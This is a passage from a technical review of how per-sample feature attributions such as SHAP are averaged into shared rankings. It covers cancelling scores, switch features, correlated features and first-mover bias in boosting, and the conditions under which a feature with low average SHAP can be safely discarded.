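The per-sample advantage for direction survived the restriction to active features. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. The numbers support this for the average they used, but the signed mean of SHAP scores is a poor choice for a linear model, as explained earlier. It would be exactly zero if the reference sentences were also the ones being averaged. Here they differ, so for a probe with weights $w_j$ it equals

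$$\Phi_j = w_j\big(\bar x_j^{\,\text{test}} - \bar x_j^{\,\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the first mean is over the 2,000 sentences and the second is over the 100 training sentences that SHAP used as a reference. Both estimate the same average activity, so their difference is mostly sampling error. The sign of $\Phi_j$ then depends largely on whether feature $j$ happened to be more active than usual in the 100 reference sentences. The same $\Phi_j$ also applies to every test sentence, so one unlucky reference sample could produce a negative correlation across all of them.

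The per-sample score of an active feature is $w_j(x_j - \bar x_j^{\,\text{ref}})$. About 87% of feature values are zero, so the reference mean is usually low and an active value will usually exceed it. The score then has the same sign as $w_j$, which is the same in every sentence. The information about the direction of an active feature's effect was therefore largely shared across samples, and the signed mean cancelled it out.

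Another experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed supports this explanation. They increased each of the 116 features instead of removing it, and averaged the effect over sentences. The direction of the effects had a correlation of 0.410 with the linear probe's weights, which give each feature one score for all sentences, and −0.054 with the averaged SHAP scores.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested cases where they knew what had changed. They added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences and measured how well the scores separated the features whose activity had changed from randomly chosen ones. Per-sample and averaged SHAP scores for the linear probe both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers instead deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, both were close to chance, at 0.520 and 0.509.

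The averages were computed on 2,000 sentences that weren't used to train the probes. These included the 100 test sentences, so the experiment tests whether scores are shared across samples, but not whether a ranking computed on training samples works on new ones. It also uses attributions for the probes to predict effects on GPT-2. If a probe and GPT-2 use the features differently, even perfect attributions for the probe would have a low correlation with the effects.

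### A feature planted in many images

An older benchmark distinguishes features that many samples contain from features that many predictions depend on. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images covering every combination of ten objects and ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

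When Yang and Kim removed the object from every image, the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about what guessing would achieve. A good attribution method should therefore give the object much more weight for the object network than for the scene network on the same images.

Yang and Kim also varied how common a planted feature was. They trained ten networks to classify scenes, with a dog in every picture of one scene for the first network, two scenes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Pictures of bamboo forests contained a dog for every network. When Yang and Kim removed it, accuracy on bamboo forests fell by between 14 and 21 percentage points for networks trained with dogs in one to six scenes, but barely changed for those trained with dogs in seven or more.

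The most common feature can be one of the least useful. For example, a dog that appears in every image gives no information about the scene, so a shared ranking should put it low. The result depends on the attribution method. Scores from Grad-CAM, which rates regions using the network's last convolutional layer, and TCAV, which rates whole concepts instead of pixels, closely followed the change in the dog's importance. Scores from the other methods changed much less.

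In another test, Yang and Kim added a patch that looked like a dog but hardly changed the network's output. Most methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave that area much more weight than before in over 80% of images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions.

Averaging wouldn't correct this mistake, because it only cancels errors that differ between samples. If an attribution method highlights any conspicuous object, a dog that appears in every image will get a high average score whether or not the network uses it.

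Yang and Kim paste an object, such as a dog, in a different place in each image, so they average attributions over the area it covers. A single pixel ranking shared across images couldn't locate the dog even if the attributions were perfect. They also object to deletion tests because these assume a unique set of important features, which may not exist. The gene expression results support that objection, since many sets of genes were interchangeable.

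### What each design can establish

These experiments differ in which samples contribute to a ranking and which samples test it, so similar scores can support different conclusions:

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sample masking of genes, Bontonou and colleagues | How many genes individual predictions need | Whether different samples need the same genes |
| Per-sample and shared masking of the same test samples, Bontonou and colleagues | How much damage is lost by using one order | Whether the order works for samples outside the average |
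| Class rankings with simulated subtypes, Bontonou and colleagues | Whether averaging within a class recovers known genes | Whether several classes share important genes |
| Masking training samples in averaged order, Bontonou and colleagues | How many top-ranked genes preserve predictions on those samples | How much better per-sample orders would do, or how new samples would respond |
| Per-sample and averaged SHAP on held-out sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed | Which scores better predict effects in individual sentences | Whether averages over training samples carry over |
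| Planted objects, Yang and Kim | Whether a method overrates a common feature that the model doesn't need | Whether a ranking of many natural features is right |

A more decisive experiment would run the held-out test described earlier with inputs ordered by shared, class and per-sample rankings, using absolute values as well as signed means. It would also need separate results for each class, since an average over 33 cancer types can hide a complete failure on a few.

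## Why can attributions that are right for each sample miss the inputs common to many?

When 33 types of tumour share one gene ranking, it loses more than half of the advantage that per-sample rankings have over random order. One likely reason is that different tumours depend on different genes. The way the scores are combined can also make a shared ranking miss an input that matters in most samples, even if every individual attribution is correct.

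### A switch that selects other features

Some models use one feature to decide which of the others to use. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) tests feature selection on artificial data of this kind, with 11 features. In one of its datasets, the label depends on

$$\gamma = \begin{cases} x_1x_2 & \text{if } x_{11} < 0 \\ x_3^2 + x_4^2 + x_5^2 + x_6^2 - 4 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

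Switch datasets are still used as benchmarks, for example in *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026). The feature $x_{11}$ matters for every sample, while each of the others matters only on one side of the switch, so we might expect a shared ranking to put $x_{11}$ first. But the plain gradient would rank it last, because a small change in $x_{11}$ almost never flips the switch.

SHAP can underrate a switch too. Take a model with three independent features: a switch $s$ that is 0 or 1, and two features $a$ and $b$ that are each −1 or 1, with all values equally likely. The output is $a$ when $s = 0$ and $b$ when $s = 1$. For a sample with $s = 0$, the exact SHAP scores are $3a/4$ for $a$, $b/4$ for $b$ and $(a-b)/4$ for $s$. Over all samples, the mean absolute attributions are 0.5 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0.25 for $s$. The switch ranks last, even though it is the only feature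 the model uses for every sample. Yet replacing $s$ with its value from a random sample changes the output in a quarter of samples, as often as replacing $a$ or $b$ does.

A shared ranking can also be right without describing any single sample. In *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) built a dataset in which feature $f_6$ determines the label for 45% of samples, $f_1$ for 35% and $f_2$ for 20%. They expect the ranking $f_6$, $f_1$, $f_2$, which orders the features by the number of samples whose label each determines.

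Uçar and Hajiramezanali ran several ranking methods ten times each. Permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time and measures the loss of accuracy, gave the expected order with two tree-based models. L2X, which selects features separately for each sample, never did. When they counted its selections, $f_1$ ranked first in all ten runs and $f_2$ ranked ahead of $f_6$ in eight.

L2X may not be entirely wrong. The values of $f_1$ are around 10 in the samples it determines and around 0 in the others, so a network could use $f_1$ to recognise which group any sample belongs to. In that case, $f_1$ would also be a switch.

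### The same evidence in different places

Averaging a feature's attributions across samples makes sense only if the feature means the same thing in every sample, as a gene does but a pixel usually doesn't. Suppose that ten photographs each contain a dog, in ten different places, and a small logo that is always in the same corner. The dog scores 10 in every photograph and the logo scores 2. Averaging by position gives 1 to each place where a dog appeared and 2 to the logo's corner, so the logo ranks first even though the dog contributed five times as much in every photograph.

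In *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2022) consider averaged pixel attributions of limited use for this reason. They trained an encoder to summarise each image in ten numbers, each meant to capture one property, and averaged the absolute attributions of those numbers over 200 images. For photographs of skin lesions, the number that tracked the lesion's size stood out.

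This gives the features a fixed meaning and may make the shared ranking easier to read, but the ranking then describes a different model, which can be much less accurate. In a test on retina scans with about 2% of the images labelled, a classifier that used the ten numbers reached a balanced accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 82.8% for the same architecture when the encoder could adapt to the task.

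### Scores that cancel

The signed mean can hide a feature. If it contributes +3 in half the samples and −3 in the rest, its contributions average to 0, although its mean absolute attribution is 3.

Attributions can cancel when averaged across samples, depending on which output they explain. Suppose a gene raises a model's "tumour" score by 3 in tumours and lowers it by 3 in healthy tissue, and the "healthy" score is the negative of the "tumour" score. If we explain the "tumour" score for every sample in a dataset with equal numbers of each class, the gene's average attribution is 0, even though the gene separates the classes perfectly. If we explain the score for each sample's own class, the gene's attribution is +3 every time.

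Scores can also cancel within a sample. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* selects channels from multi-sensor recordings, first averaging each channel's attributions over time. A channel that contributes +3 in the first half of a recording and −3 in the second half therefore gets 0, and taking absolute values across samples afterwards can't recover its contribution. The method then keeps only channels that rank high by both the signed mean and the mean absolute attribution. This suits someone looking for channels with a consistent role, but it drops any channel whose effect changes direction between samples.

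### A few samples with very large scores

Because the mean absolute attribution combines the size of an effect with its prevalence, a rare feature can outrank a common one.

In the toy model, suppose we raise P4's contribution in sample 4 from 5 to 20 and leave everything else alone, including the 3 that S contributes to every sample. Four ways of summarising the scores then give:

| | S | P1, P2 and P3 (each) | P4 |
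|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 3 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Mean after scaling each sample's scores to sum to 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Share of samples with a non-zero score | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Range (highest score minus lowest) | 0 | 5 | 20 |

P4 now has the highest mean, although it matters for only one sample in four. Scaling puts S back in first place. Both rankings are right, and which one to use depends on what we care about. P4 has the larger total effect, because removing it lowers the average output by 5 and removing S lowers it by only 3. But S affects more samples, because removing it changes all four outputs.

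Scaling limits the influence of any one sample. However large P4's contribution becomes, its scaled mean can't exceed 0.25, and S's can't fall below 0.28. But scaling doesn't help when private effects are large in every sample. If all four private features contributed 13, each would have a scaled mean of 0.20 and S would have 0.19.

### How developers read the average

For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers in 2020 about their use of explanation tools. The interviews weren't designed to study shared rankings, but all ten developers said they used rankings by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work. Some already knew that such rankings miss rare features with a large influence.

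Okeson and colleagues then compared four summaries of a feature's SHAP scores over the training samples: the mean absolute attribution, the range, the "typical range" between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of samples in which the feature is among the top three. They used one model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, based on US census data (the Adult dataset), and another that predicts the risk of death, based on data from a long-running health survey (NHANES).

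In the income model, capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. In the mortality model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count ranked high by typical range. The white cell count therefore probably affects predictions for more people, while the red cell count's large range may come from outliers.

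These summaries measure different things, and the two ranges are a poor way to find shared inputs. In the table above, S has a range of 0 because its score is the same in every sample. The top-three share is better suited to finding shared inputs, although it ignores how large the effects are.

Seven of the ten developers returned for a second interview. They first described one of the two models using the standard ranking and plots of the individual scores, and then saw all four rankings. Five looked for features whose rank differed between rankings and tried to work out why. One concluded that outliers had pushed capital gain into the top three when features were ranked by mean. Another, looking into a feature that ranked high by top-three share, found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is probably a data error.

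The extra rankings also made the developers less certain. One said they had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". That is reasonable, since the plots in the first part already contained the same information and most of the developers had still described the model in terms of a few top features. The developers also worried that comparing rankings would take too long. The study had seven participants, who all saw the standard ranking first, so it can't show how common these reactions are or whether they lead to better decisions.

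### Common features that collect noise

Attributions usually contain small errors, which may be harmless in any one explanation but add up across samples for features that appear often. Taking absolute values makes this worse because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. For example, a useless feature with an error of +1 or −1 in every sample has a mean absolute attribution of 1, while a feature that contributes 5 in a tenth of samples and 0 in the rest has a mean of only 0.5.

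*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) examines this problem in text. It uses Anchor, a method that marks a word as important if the prediction usually stays the same when other words in the document change at random. The simplest way to rank words is to count how often Anchor marks them, but this favours common words. Dividing that count by the number of times the word occurs favours rare words, because a word that appears once and is marked gets a perfect score.

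For example, suppose that Anchor marks 5,000 words in a collection and leaves 100,000 unmarked:

| | Occurrences | Times marked | Share marked | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | −0.018 |
| "broke" | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0.047 |
| "narrower" | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.0004 |

Ranking by count puts "the" first, and ranking by share puts "narrower" first. The last column uses Mor and colleagues' proposed correction. With their setting, a word's score is twice its share of all marked words minus its share of all unmarked words, and "broke" ranks first.

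The actual lists for genuine (non-spam) toy reviews look similar. The top ten words by count included "it", "the", "to", "this" and "was". The top ten by share included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The corrected list included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", but also "not", "but" and "it". Some of these common words may belong there, since "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

When Mor and colleagues deleted the top 20 words from every document, the ranking by count did about as well as the corrected one, and the ranking by share did worse. Deleting a fixed list of rare words leaves most documents unchanged. Dividing helped a lot in van der Linden and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their deletion rule skips absent words and so doesn't penalize a list of rare ones.

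### Redundant features and first-mover bias

Several features can carry the same information. Suppose a tumour's size contributes 6 to every prediction, and the data contain radius, perimeter and area as interchangeable measurements of size. If the attributions split the credit equally, each measurement gets 2 and ranks below texture, which contributes 3. No measurement of size then ranks first in any sample, even though size is the most important property in all of them.

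A model can also concentrate on one of the measurements, and which one may be arbitrary. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, study how this happens in gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. Their explanation has three steps:

1. Two correlated features are about equally useful for the first split, and a tiny numerical difference decides which one the tree uses.
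2. That split removes part of the signal from the errors, so both features become less useful to later trees. The feature chosen first keeps a slight advantage, because the remaining errors still fit it a little better.
3. Over thousands of trees, this advantage builds up, and the first feature collects most of the credit for the group.

To test this, Caraker and colleagues made groups of five features that had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and were equally related to the outcome. As they added trees to a single model, the top feature's share of its group's importance kept rising. When they instead divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the SHAP scores, the share stayed flat.

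They also measured stability, the average rank correlation between rankings from repeated runs:

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 |
| The most accurate of 30 models | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Average over models with different random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 |

The large model was the least stable even when the features were uncorrelated, so first-mover bias can't be the whole reason. But the gap between it and the averaged models doubled, from 0.020 to 0.040, which fits first-mover bias as a partial explanation. The differences were much bigger on a real breast cancer dataset with 30 features, where 21 pairs of features had correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. Choosing the most accurate model gave a stability of 0.376, and averaging over random seeds gave 0.862. On artificial data with nonlinear effects, averaging clearly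 helped at a correlation of 0.9 but hardly at all at 0.5.

Averaging over models makes the ranking repeatable by splitting the credit among equivalent features. This brings back the first problem, because each of five equivalent features gets about a fifth of the credit. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that they chose equal credit as a target. If a model uses only the radius, an attribution that gives the radius all the credit is correct for that model.

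In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every pair). If two equally good models rank correlated features such as radius and perimeter in opposite orders, any fixed order of the two contradicts one of the models. Avoiding this requires either letting the ranking change with the model or reporting a tie. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable attributions. They also derive that, under simplified assumptions about boosting, the first feature's attribution is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times that of each other feature in its group, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9.

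*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) argues for combining the models first and then explaining the combined model, since many importance measures give a different result if we explain each model separately and average the explanations. The two approaches agree for SHAP scores of individual predictions because these scores are linear in the model $f$, so the average of 30 models' scores is the score for their average output. The approaches differ if we take absolute values of the scores before averaging over the models.

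### Either-or rules

Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is present, plus 0.3 if a third is present, and every sample has all three. Removing either of the first two alone changes nothing, while removing the third lowers the output by 0.3. An attribution method that removes one feature at a time therefore gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.3 in every sample, and averaging across samples gives the same scores. The first two features rank below the third, although removing both together would lower the output from 1.3 to 0.3.

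SHAP handles this case better because it also measures each feature's effect when other features are already missing. With zero as the reference, it gives the two interchangeable features 0.5 each and the third feature 0.3. But with four interchangeable features instead of two, each would get 0.25 and rank below the third feature. The many interchangeable genes in the tumour models could lower each other's scores in the same way.

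A deletion test can also go wrong here because it makes whichever of the two features it removes first look useless, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. In this example, the output after one removal is 1.3 with SHAP's order and 1 when the third feature is removed first. After two removals, it is 0.3 with SHAP's order and still 1 with the other. So SHAP's order is much better, but a test that stopped after one removal would favour the other order.

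### When averaging works

Averaging takes little computation once the individual attributions exist, and it works well when each feature's effects point in the same direction across samples and different features have effects of similar size. The mean then depends mainly on how many samples a feature affects, so ranking features by total effect gives nearly the same order as ranking them by number of samples affected. Lundberg and colleagues also found that combining explanations from many samples made it easier to detect which features an outcome truly depended on.

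Averaging attributions can work even when samples rely on different features. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* includes an artificial dataset with 40 channels, 20 of them informative. Each sample has short waves in two randomly chosen informative channels, and the label depends on the sum of their frequencies. Each informative channel matters in only about a tenth of samples. Averaging attributions over 100 training samples identified 19 of the 20 informative channels and none of the others. This probably worked because the waves mattered about equally wherever they appeared, while the uninformative channels had scores near zero.

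That was the best of four configurations. It replaced one channel at a time with an average of the class means. With zeros instead, the same method found only 4 channels. SHAP found 9 with that average and 2 with zeros.

Experiments by Mor and colleagues suggest that single words can also have effects shared by many documents. "Small" was one of the top words for genuine toy reviews, so they added the sentence "It is just a small item" to every spam review. The classifier's accuracy fell by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small". They report only a few such sentences, all written by hand, so the results don't show that every top word has such a broad effect.

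On four real datasets with 50 to 144 channels, the most accurate configuration in the time series study discarded 82% of the channels on average. Classifiers retrained on the remaining channels averaged 69.2% accuracy, compared with 66.5% with every channel. A simpler method that ranks channels by the distance between class averages, without computing attributions, reached 69.7% but discarded only 65% of the channels.

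## Can an input with a low average attribution be discarded?

Researchers also use shared rankings to drop the features with the lowest average attributions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that this can be unsafe with SHAP, because a feature can have a SHAP value of zero on every sample and still change the model's output. They also find that shuffling the data before computing the scores solves this problem.

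### What it means to discard a feature

Their results concern interventional SHAP, the version defined at the start, which fills in missing features with values drawn from the data. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, the aggregate SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\bar\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,|\phi_j(x)|$$

This is the mean absolute attribution over the whole population instead of a sample.

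We can discard feature $j$ over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on every other feature get the same output. We can then compute the output without feature $j$.

Whether a feature can be discarded depends on which inputs we consider. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example of a model that outputs the average of two features that are always equal in the data. On the data, we can discard either feature, because the other one determines the output, but not both. If we also consider inputs on which the two features differ, we can't discard either.

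### A feature that scores zero on every sample

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane. The first feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring, although the model's output clearly varies with that feature. This is possible because SHAP combines one sample's first coordinate with other samples' second coordinates. Many of these combinations fall off the ring, where the model's outputs can cancel the feature's effect on the real data.

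A ring of only four points is enough to show this. Suppose that the data consist of $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ in equal numbers, and the model is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1(1-4x_2^2)$$

On all four points, the output is simply $x_1$. With two features, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is the average of its effect when we reveal it first and its effect when we reveal it second:

$$\phi_1(x) = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x_1,X_2)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\big) + \tfrac12\big(f(x_1,x_2) - \mathbb{E}[f(X_1,x_2)]\big)$$

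At $(1,0)$, $f(1,X_2)$ is 1 for half the samples and −3 for the other half, so it averages −1. The other two expectations are zero, and $f(1,0)$ is 1. The SHAP value is therefore $\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(1) = 0$. The terms cancel in the same way at $(-1,0)$, and every term is zero at the other two points.

Since the scores have to add up to the difference from the average prediction, $x_2$ receives all of the attribution. But on these data we could discard $x_2$ and still need $x_1$. The ranking is backwards because of the value −3, which the model only outputs at points such as $(1,1)$ that never occur.

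### Including the combinations that never occur

The solution is to compute SHAP values at those other points too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended distribution $\mu^*$, in which the features are independent and each keeps its marginal distribution. Its support, called the extended support, contains every combination of values that the features take individually. In the four-point example, it contains all nine pairs of values from −1, 0 and 1.

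Their main theorem is that we can discard feature $j$ over the extended support if and only if $\phi_j(x) = 0$ for every $x$ in the extended support. It holds for any data distribution and essentially any function. One direction is easy because interventional SHAP, unlike the conditional version described earlier, always gives zero to a feature that the function does not depend on.

For two features, the other direction takes only a few lines. If $\phi_1$ is zero at every combination, rearranging the formula above gives

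$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathbb{E}[f(X_1,x_2)] + \mathbb{E}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_1,X_2)]$$

Averaging both sides over $X_2$, with $x_1$ fixed, turns the left side into $\mathbb{E}[f(x_1,X_2)]$ and the right side into a constant minus $\mathbb{E}[f(x_1,X_2)]$. So $\mathbb{E}[f(x_1,X_2)]$ must be constant, and therefore, by the equation, $f$ depends only on $x_2$. The averaging step requires the equation to hold for every combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so zero scores on the data alone aren't enough.

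With more features, the proof splits the SHAP value into $\phi_j = A - B$. Here $A$ is a weighted average of the outputs when we know feature $j$ and various sets of other features, and $B$ is the same average without feature $j$. $B$ doesn't depend on $x_j$. If $\phi_j$ is zero everywhere, $A$ equals $B$, so $A$ doesn't depend on $x_j$ either. $A$ includes the full function $f$ with weight $1/d$, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the other terms can't cancel it. We can therefore recover $f$ from $A$ without introducing a dependence on $x_j$, so $f$ doesn't depend on $x_j$.

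### Small scores

Scores in practice are usually small rather than exactly zero. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, suppose that we compute the SHAP values with $\mu^*$ and also average their absolute values over $\mu^*$. If the result for feature $j$ is at most $\epsilon$, there is a function $g$ that ignores feature $j$ and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu^*}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big] \le d^2\epsilon$$

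The factor $d^2$ appears because recovering $f$ from $A$ can magnify errors by up to $d$.

This guarantee is weak when there are many features. A function that always outputs 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from $f$, so its mean squared error is at most 0.25 without using any features. The bound is therefore informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(4d^2)$. This threshold is about 0.00002 for the income dataset with 104 columns, and about one billionth for the 15,401 genes in the tumour study.

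The actual error is often much smaller than the bound. When features are independent, as they are under $\mu^*$, we can write any function as a sum of uncorrelated terms, each involving one feature or an interaction between several. SHAP splits each term equally among its features. If no term involves more than $k$ features, discarding feature $j$ adds an error of at most $k^2$ times the average of its squared SHAP values. For a sum of decision trees of depth 6, the factor $k^2$ is 36, whereas $d^2$ is 10,816 for the income data.

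This also helps when discarding several features. With independent features, the squared error from discarding them together is at most the sum of the squared errors from discarding each one, so discarding ten features with scores of at most $\epsilon$ gives a squared error of at most $10d^2\epsilon$. No such rule holds on the original data, as the example of two equal features shows.

### KernelSHAP and the shuffling algorithm

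Exact SHAP values require a calculation for every subset of the features, so most people use an approximation called KernelSHAP. It picks random sets of features, keeps those features' values from the sample being explained, takes the rest from other samples, and runs the model. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output based on which features were kept, and uses the coefficients as scores.

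Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove their guarantee for KernelSHAP directly, so it doesn't depend on how closely KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values. This works because the scores that KernelSHAP approaches with unlimited data are also a weighted combination of the outputs for different feature sets, and again include $f$ with weight $1/d$. For outputs between 0 and 1 and independently drawn samples, the error bound becomes

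$$d^2(\epsilon + \eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the gap between the average KernelSHAP scores on the available data and their values with unlimited data. There is no exact formula for how fast $\eta$ shrinks, but earlier experiments found that KernelSHAP converges quickly.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table independently, which approximates drawing from $\mu^*$.
2. Run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table, using its rows both as the samples to explain and as the source of replacement values.
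3. Average the absolute scores for each feature.

The SHAP software doesn't need to change. In the four-point example with exact SHAP values, moving to the extended distribution raises the average score of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5, while $x_2$ stays at 0.5. Shuffling also removes the need to choose between interventional and conditional SHAP, since the two agree when features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note.

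### What the guarantee leaves out

A low score after shuffling is a reason to discard a feature, but a high score isn't a reason to keep it. In the four-point example, we don't need $x_2$ for any real sample, but it still scores 0.5 after shuffling because it affects the output on combinations of values that never occur.

This matters because scientists mostly look at the top of the ranking. Of the ten papers that Bhattacharjee and colleagues list, one picks out the top 20 of 48 variables for predicting physiological age and another examines the top 4 of 32 in wastewater treatment. They observe that scientists are cautious about deleting features and mainly use the scores to choose some for closer study, but the theorems don't justify that use.

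The guarantee is also about the model's function, not the information in the data. A feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero but can still be informative. And if a model outputs the average of two equal features, as in the example from Raskutti and colleagues, both get positive scores although neither adds anything once we know the other. A biologist who wants to know which genes are informative therefore can't rely on these scores alone, whether high or low.

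The error bound is an average over shuffled rows, many of which may be unrealistic. If a feature's score is exactly zero on the whole extended support, we can discard the feature on the real data, which the extended support contains. But if the average error on shuffled rows is merely small, the error on real rows may still be larger. Suppose ten yes-or-no features always agree in the real data, and each is "yes" half the time. After shuffling, all ten agree in only one row in 512, so large errors on every realistic row would barely affect the average.

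Bhattacharjee and colleagues intend their algorithm to make a common practice safer. They don't recommend it as a first choice for eliminating features, since better methods exist.

### How likely is the counterexample in a trained model?

None of these studies measures how often trained models depend on a feature with a low average attribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used linear programming, an optimisation method, to find functions that depend on a feature as much as possible while its SHAP values on the data are all zero. This shows that such functions exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Someone could also build one deliberately, as Slack and colleagues did in 2020 when they used SHAP's reliance on unrealistic inputs to make an unfair model look fair.

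An input can be ranked misleadingly low without the coincidence that an exact zero requires. If we replace the 4 in the four-point model with a number $c$, the output on the data is still $x_1$ for any $c$. The SHAP values at $(1,0)$ become $1 - c/4$ for $x_1$ and $c/4$ for $x_2$. The value for $x_1$ is zero only when $c = 4$, but it is smaller in absolute value than the value for $x_2$ whenever $c$ is above 2. The data can't determine $c$, so the ranking depends on how the model extrapolates. Partial masking seems much more plausible in trained models than perfect masking.

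Simpler models may be less prone to the problem. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of one prediction informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. SHAP explanations are informative if we know that the model is a shallow decision tree, but not if it could be any decision tree. However, this result is about single explanations rather than averages, and the four-point function has the problem even though it is quite simple.

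An input can have a zero attribution at an individual sample and still be relevant to the prediction, even when every combination of inputs is equally likely. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a classifier that outputs $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. When all three features are 1, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ together guarantee the prediction and $x_2$ alone doesn't. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires zeros everywhere. The score of $x_1$ is 1/4 or −1/4 whenever $x_2$ and $x_3$ differ, so its average absolute value is 1/8.

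### Do the Shapley axioms justify selecting features this way?

Papers often defend Shapley values by citing their axioms. The Shapley value is the only rule for which:

- the scores add up to the total payoff
- features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores
- a feature that never contributes gets zero
- the scores for a sum of two payoffs are the sums of the scores for each

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue in *Shapley values for feature selection* that these axioms can work against selecting features. Dividing credit fairly among all the features is a different problem from finding a small set that predicts well.

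For example, suppose that features A and B are copies of each other. Either one improves a model's predictions by 6 points, and having both adds no more. Feature C always adds 2 points. The Shapley values are 3 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. If we keep the two highest-scoring features, A and B, we get 6 points, but A and C would give us 8. The scores satisfy all four axioms. A and B have to get equal scores because they contribute equally, but once we have A, we no longer need B.

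This can happen even when features aren't copies of each other. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome, with random noise added at each step. Individually, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance. Once we know $X_3$, the other two add nothing. They still have positive Shapley values (1/3 for $X_1$ and 5/6 for $X_2$, compared with 11/6 for $X_3$) because they help in models that lack $X_3$.

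Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question why a feature's importance should depend on all these smaller models. Someone choosing features only needs to know how well the sets they might keep would perform, and an average over every possible set can hide that.

Mean absolute SHAP values don't satisfy all of the axioms. The sum of a model $f$ and its negative $-f$ is always zero, so every feature's SHAP value for the sum is zero. The two models' signed scores also sum to zero, as the axioms require, but their mean absolute scores sum to twice the mean absolute score for $f$.

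## Do rankings from training samples hold for new samples?

A shared ranking computed on training samples can fail on new samples for four reasons. The new samples may differ from the old ones by chance, the model may have memorised details of its training samples, someone may have retrained the model, or the population may have changed. A ranking can survive one of these changes and fail under another, so each needs a test that varies one thing and holds the rest fixed:

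| What changes | What stays fixed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The draw of samples | Model and population | Compare rankings from two random halves of the held-out samples |
| Whether the model trained on the samples | Model and population | Compare a ranking from training samples with one from held-out samples |
| The model | The samples explained | Retrain, then explain the same held-out samples again |
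| The population | The model | Compare rankings from old and new samples, none of them used in training |

Averages from two groups of samples usually differ by chance, so the agreement between two held-out halves is the baseline for the other tests. If rankings from the two halves have a correlation of 0.9, and rankings from equally large groups of training and held-out samples do too, there is no sign of overfitting.

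### Explaining samples the model has memorised

In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) trained a random forest to predict Titanic passengers' survival from their age, sex, class of travel and passenger ID. A random forest averages many decision trees, each fitted to a random draw of the training samples. The samples a tree didn't use, called its out-of-bag samples, can serve as new samples for that tree.

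The passenger ID is unrelated to survival, but it differs for every passenger, so a tree can use it to single out individuals. SHAP gave the ID a sizeable score, and computing the SHAP values only on out-of-bag samples didn't solve the problem.

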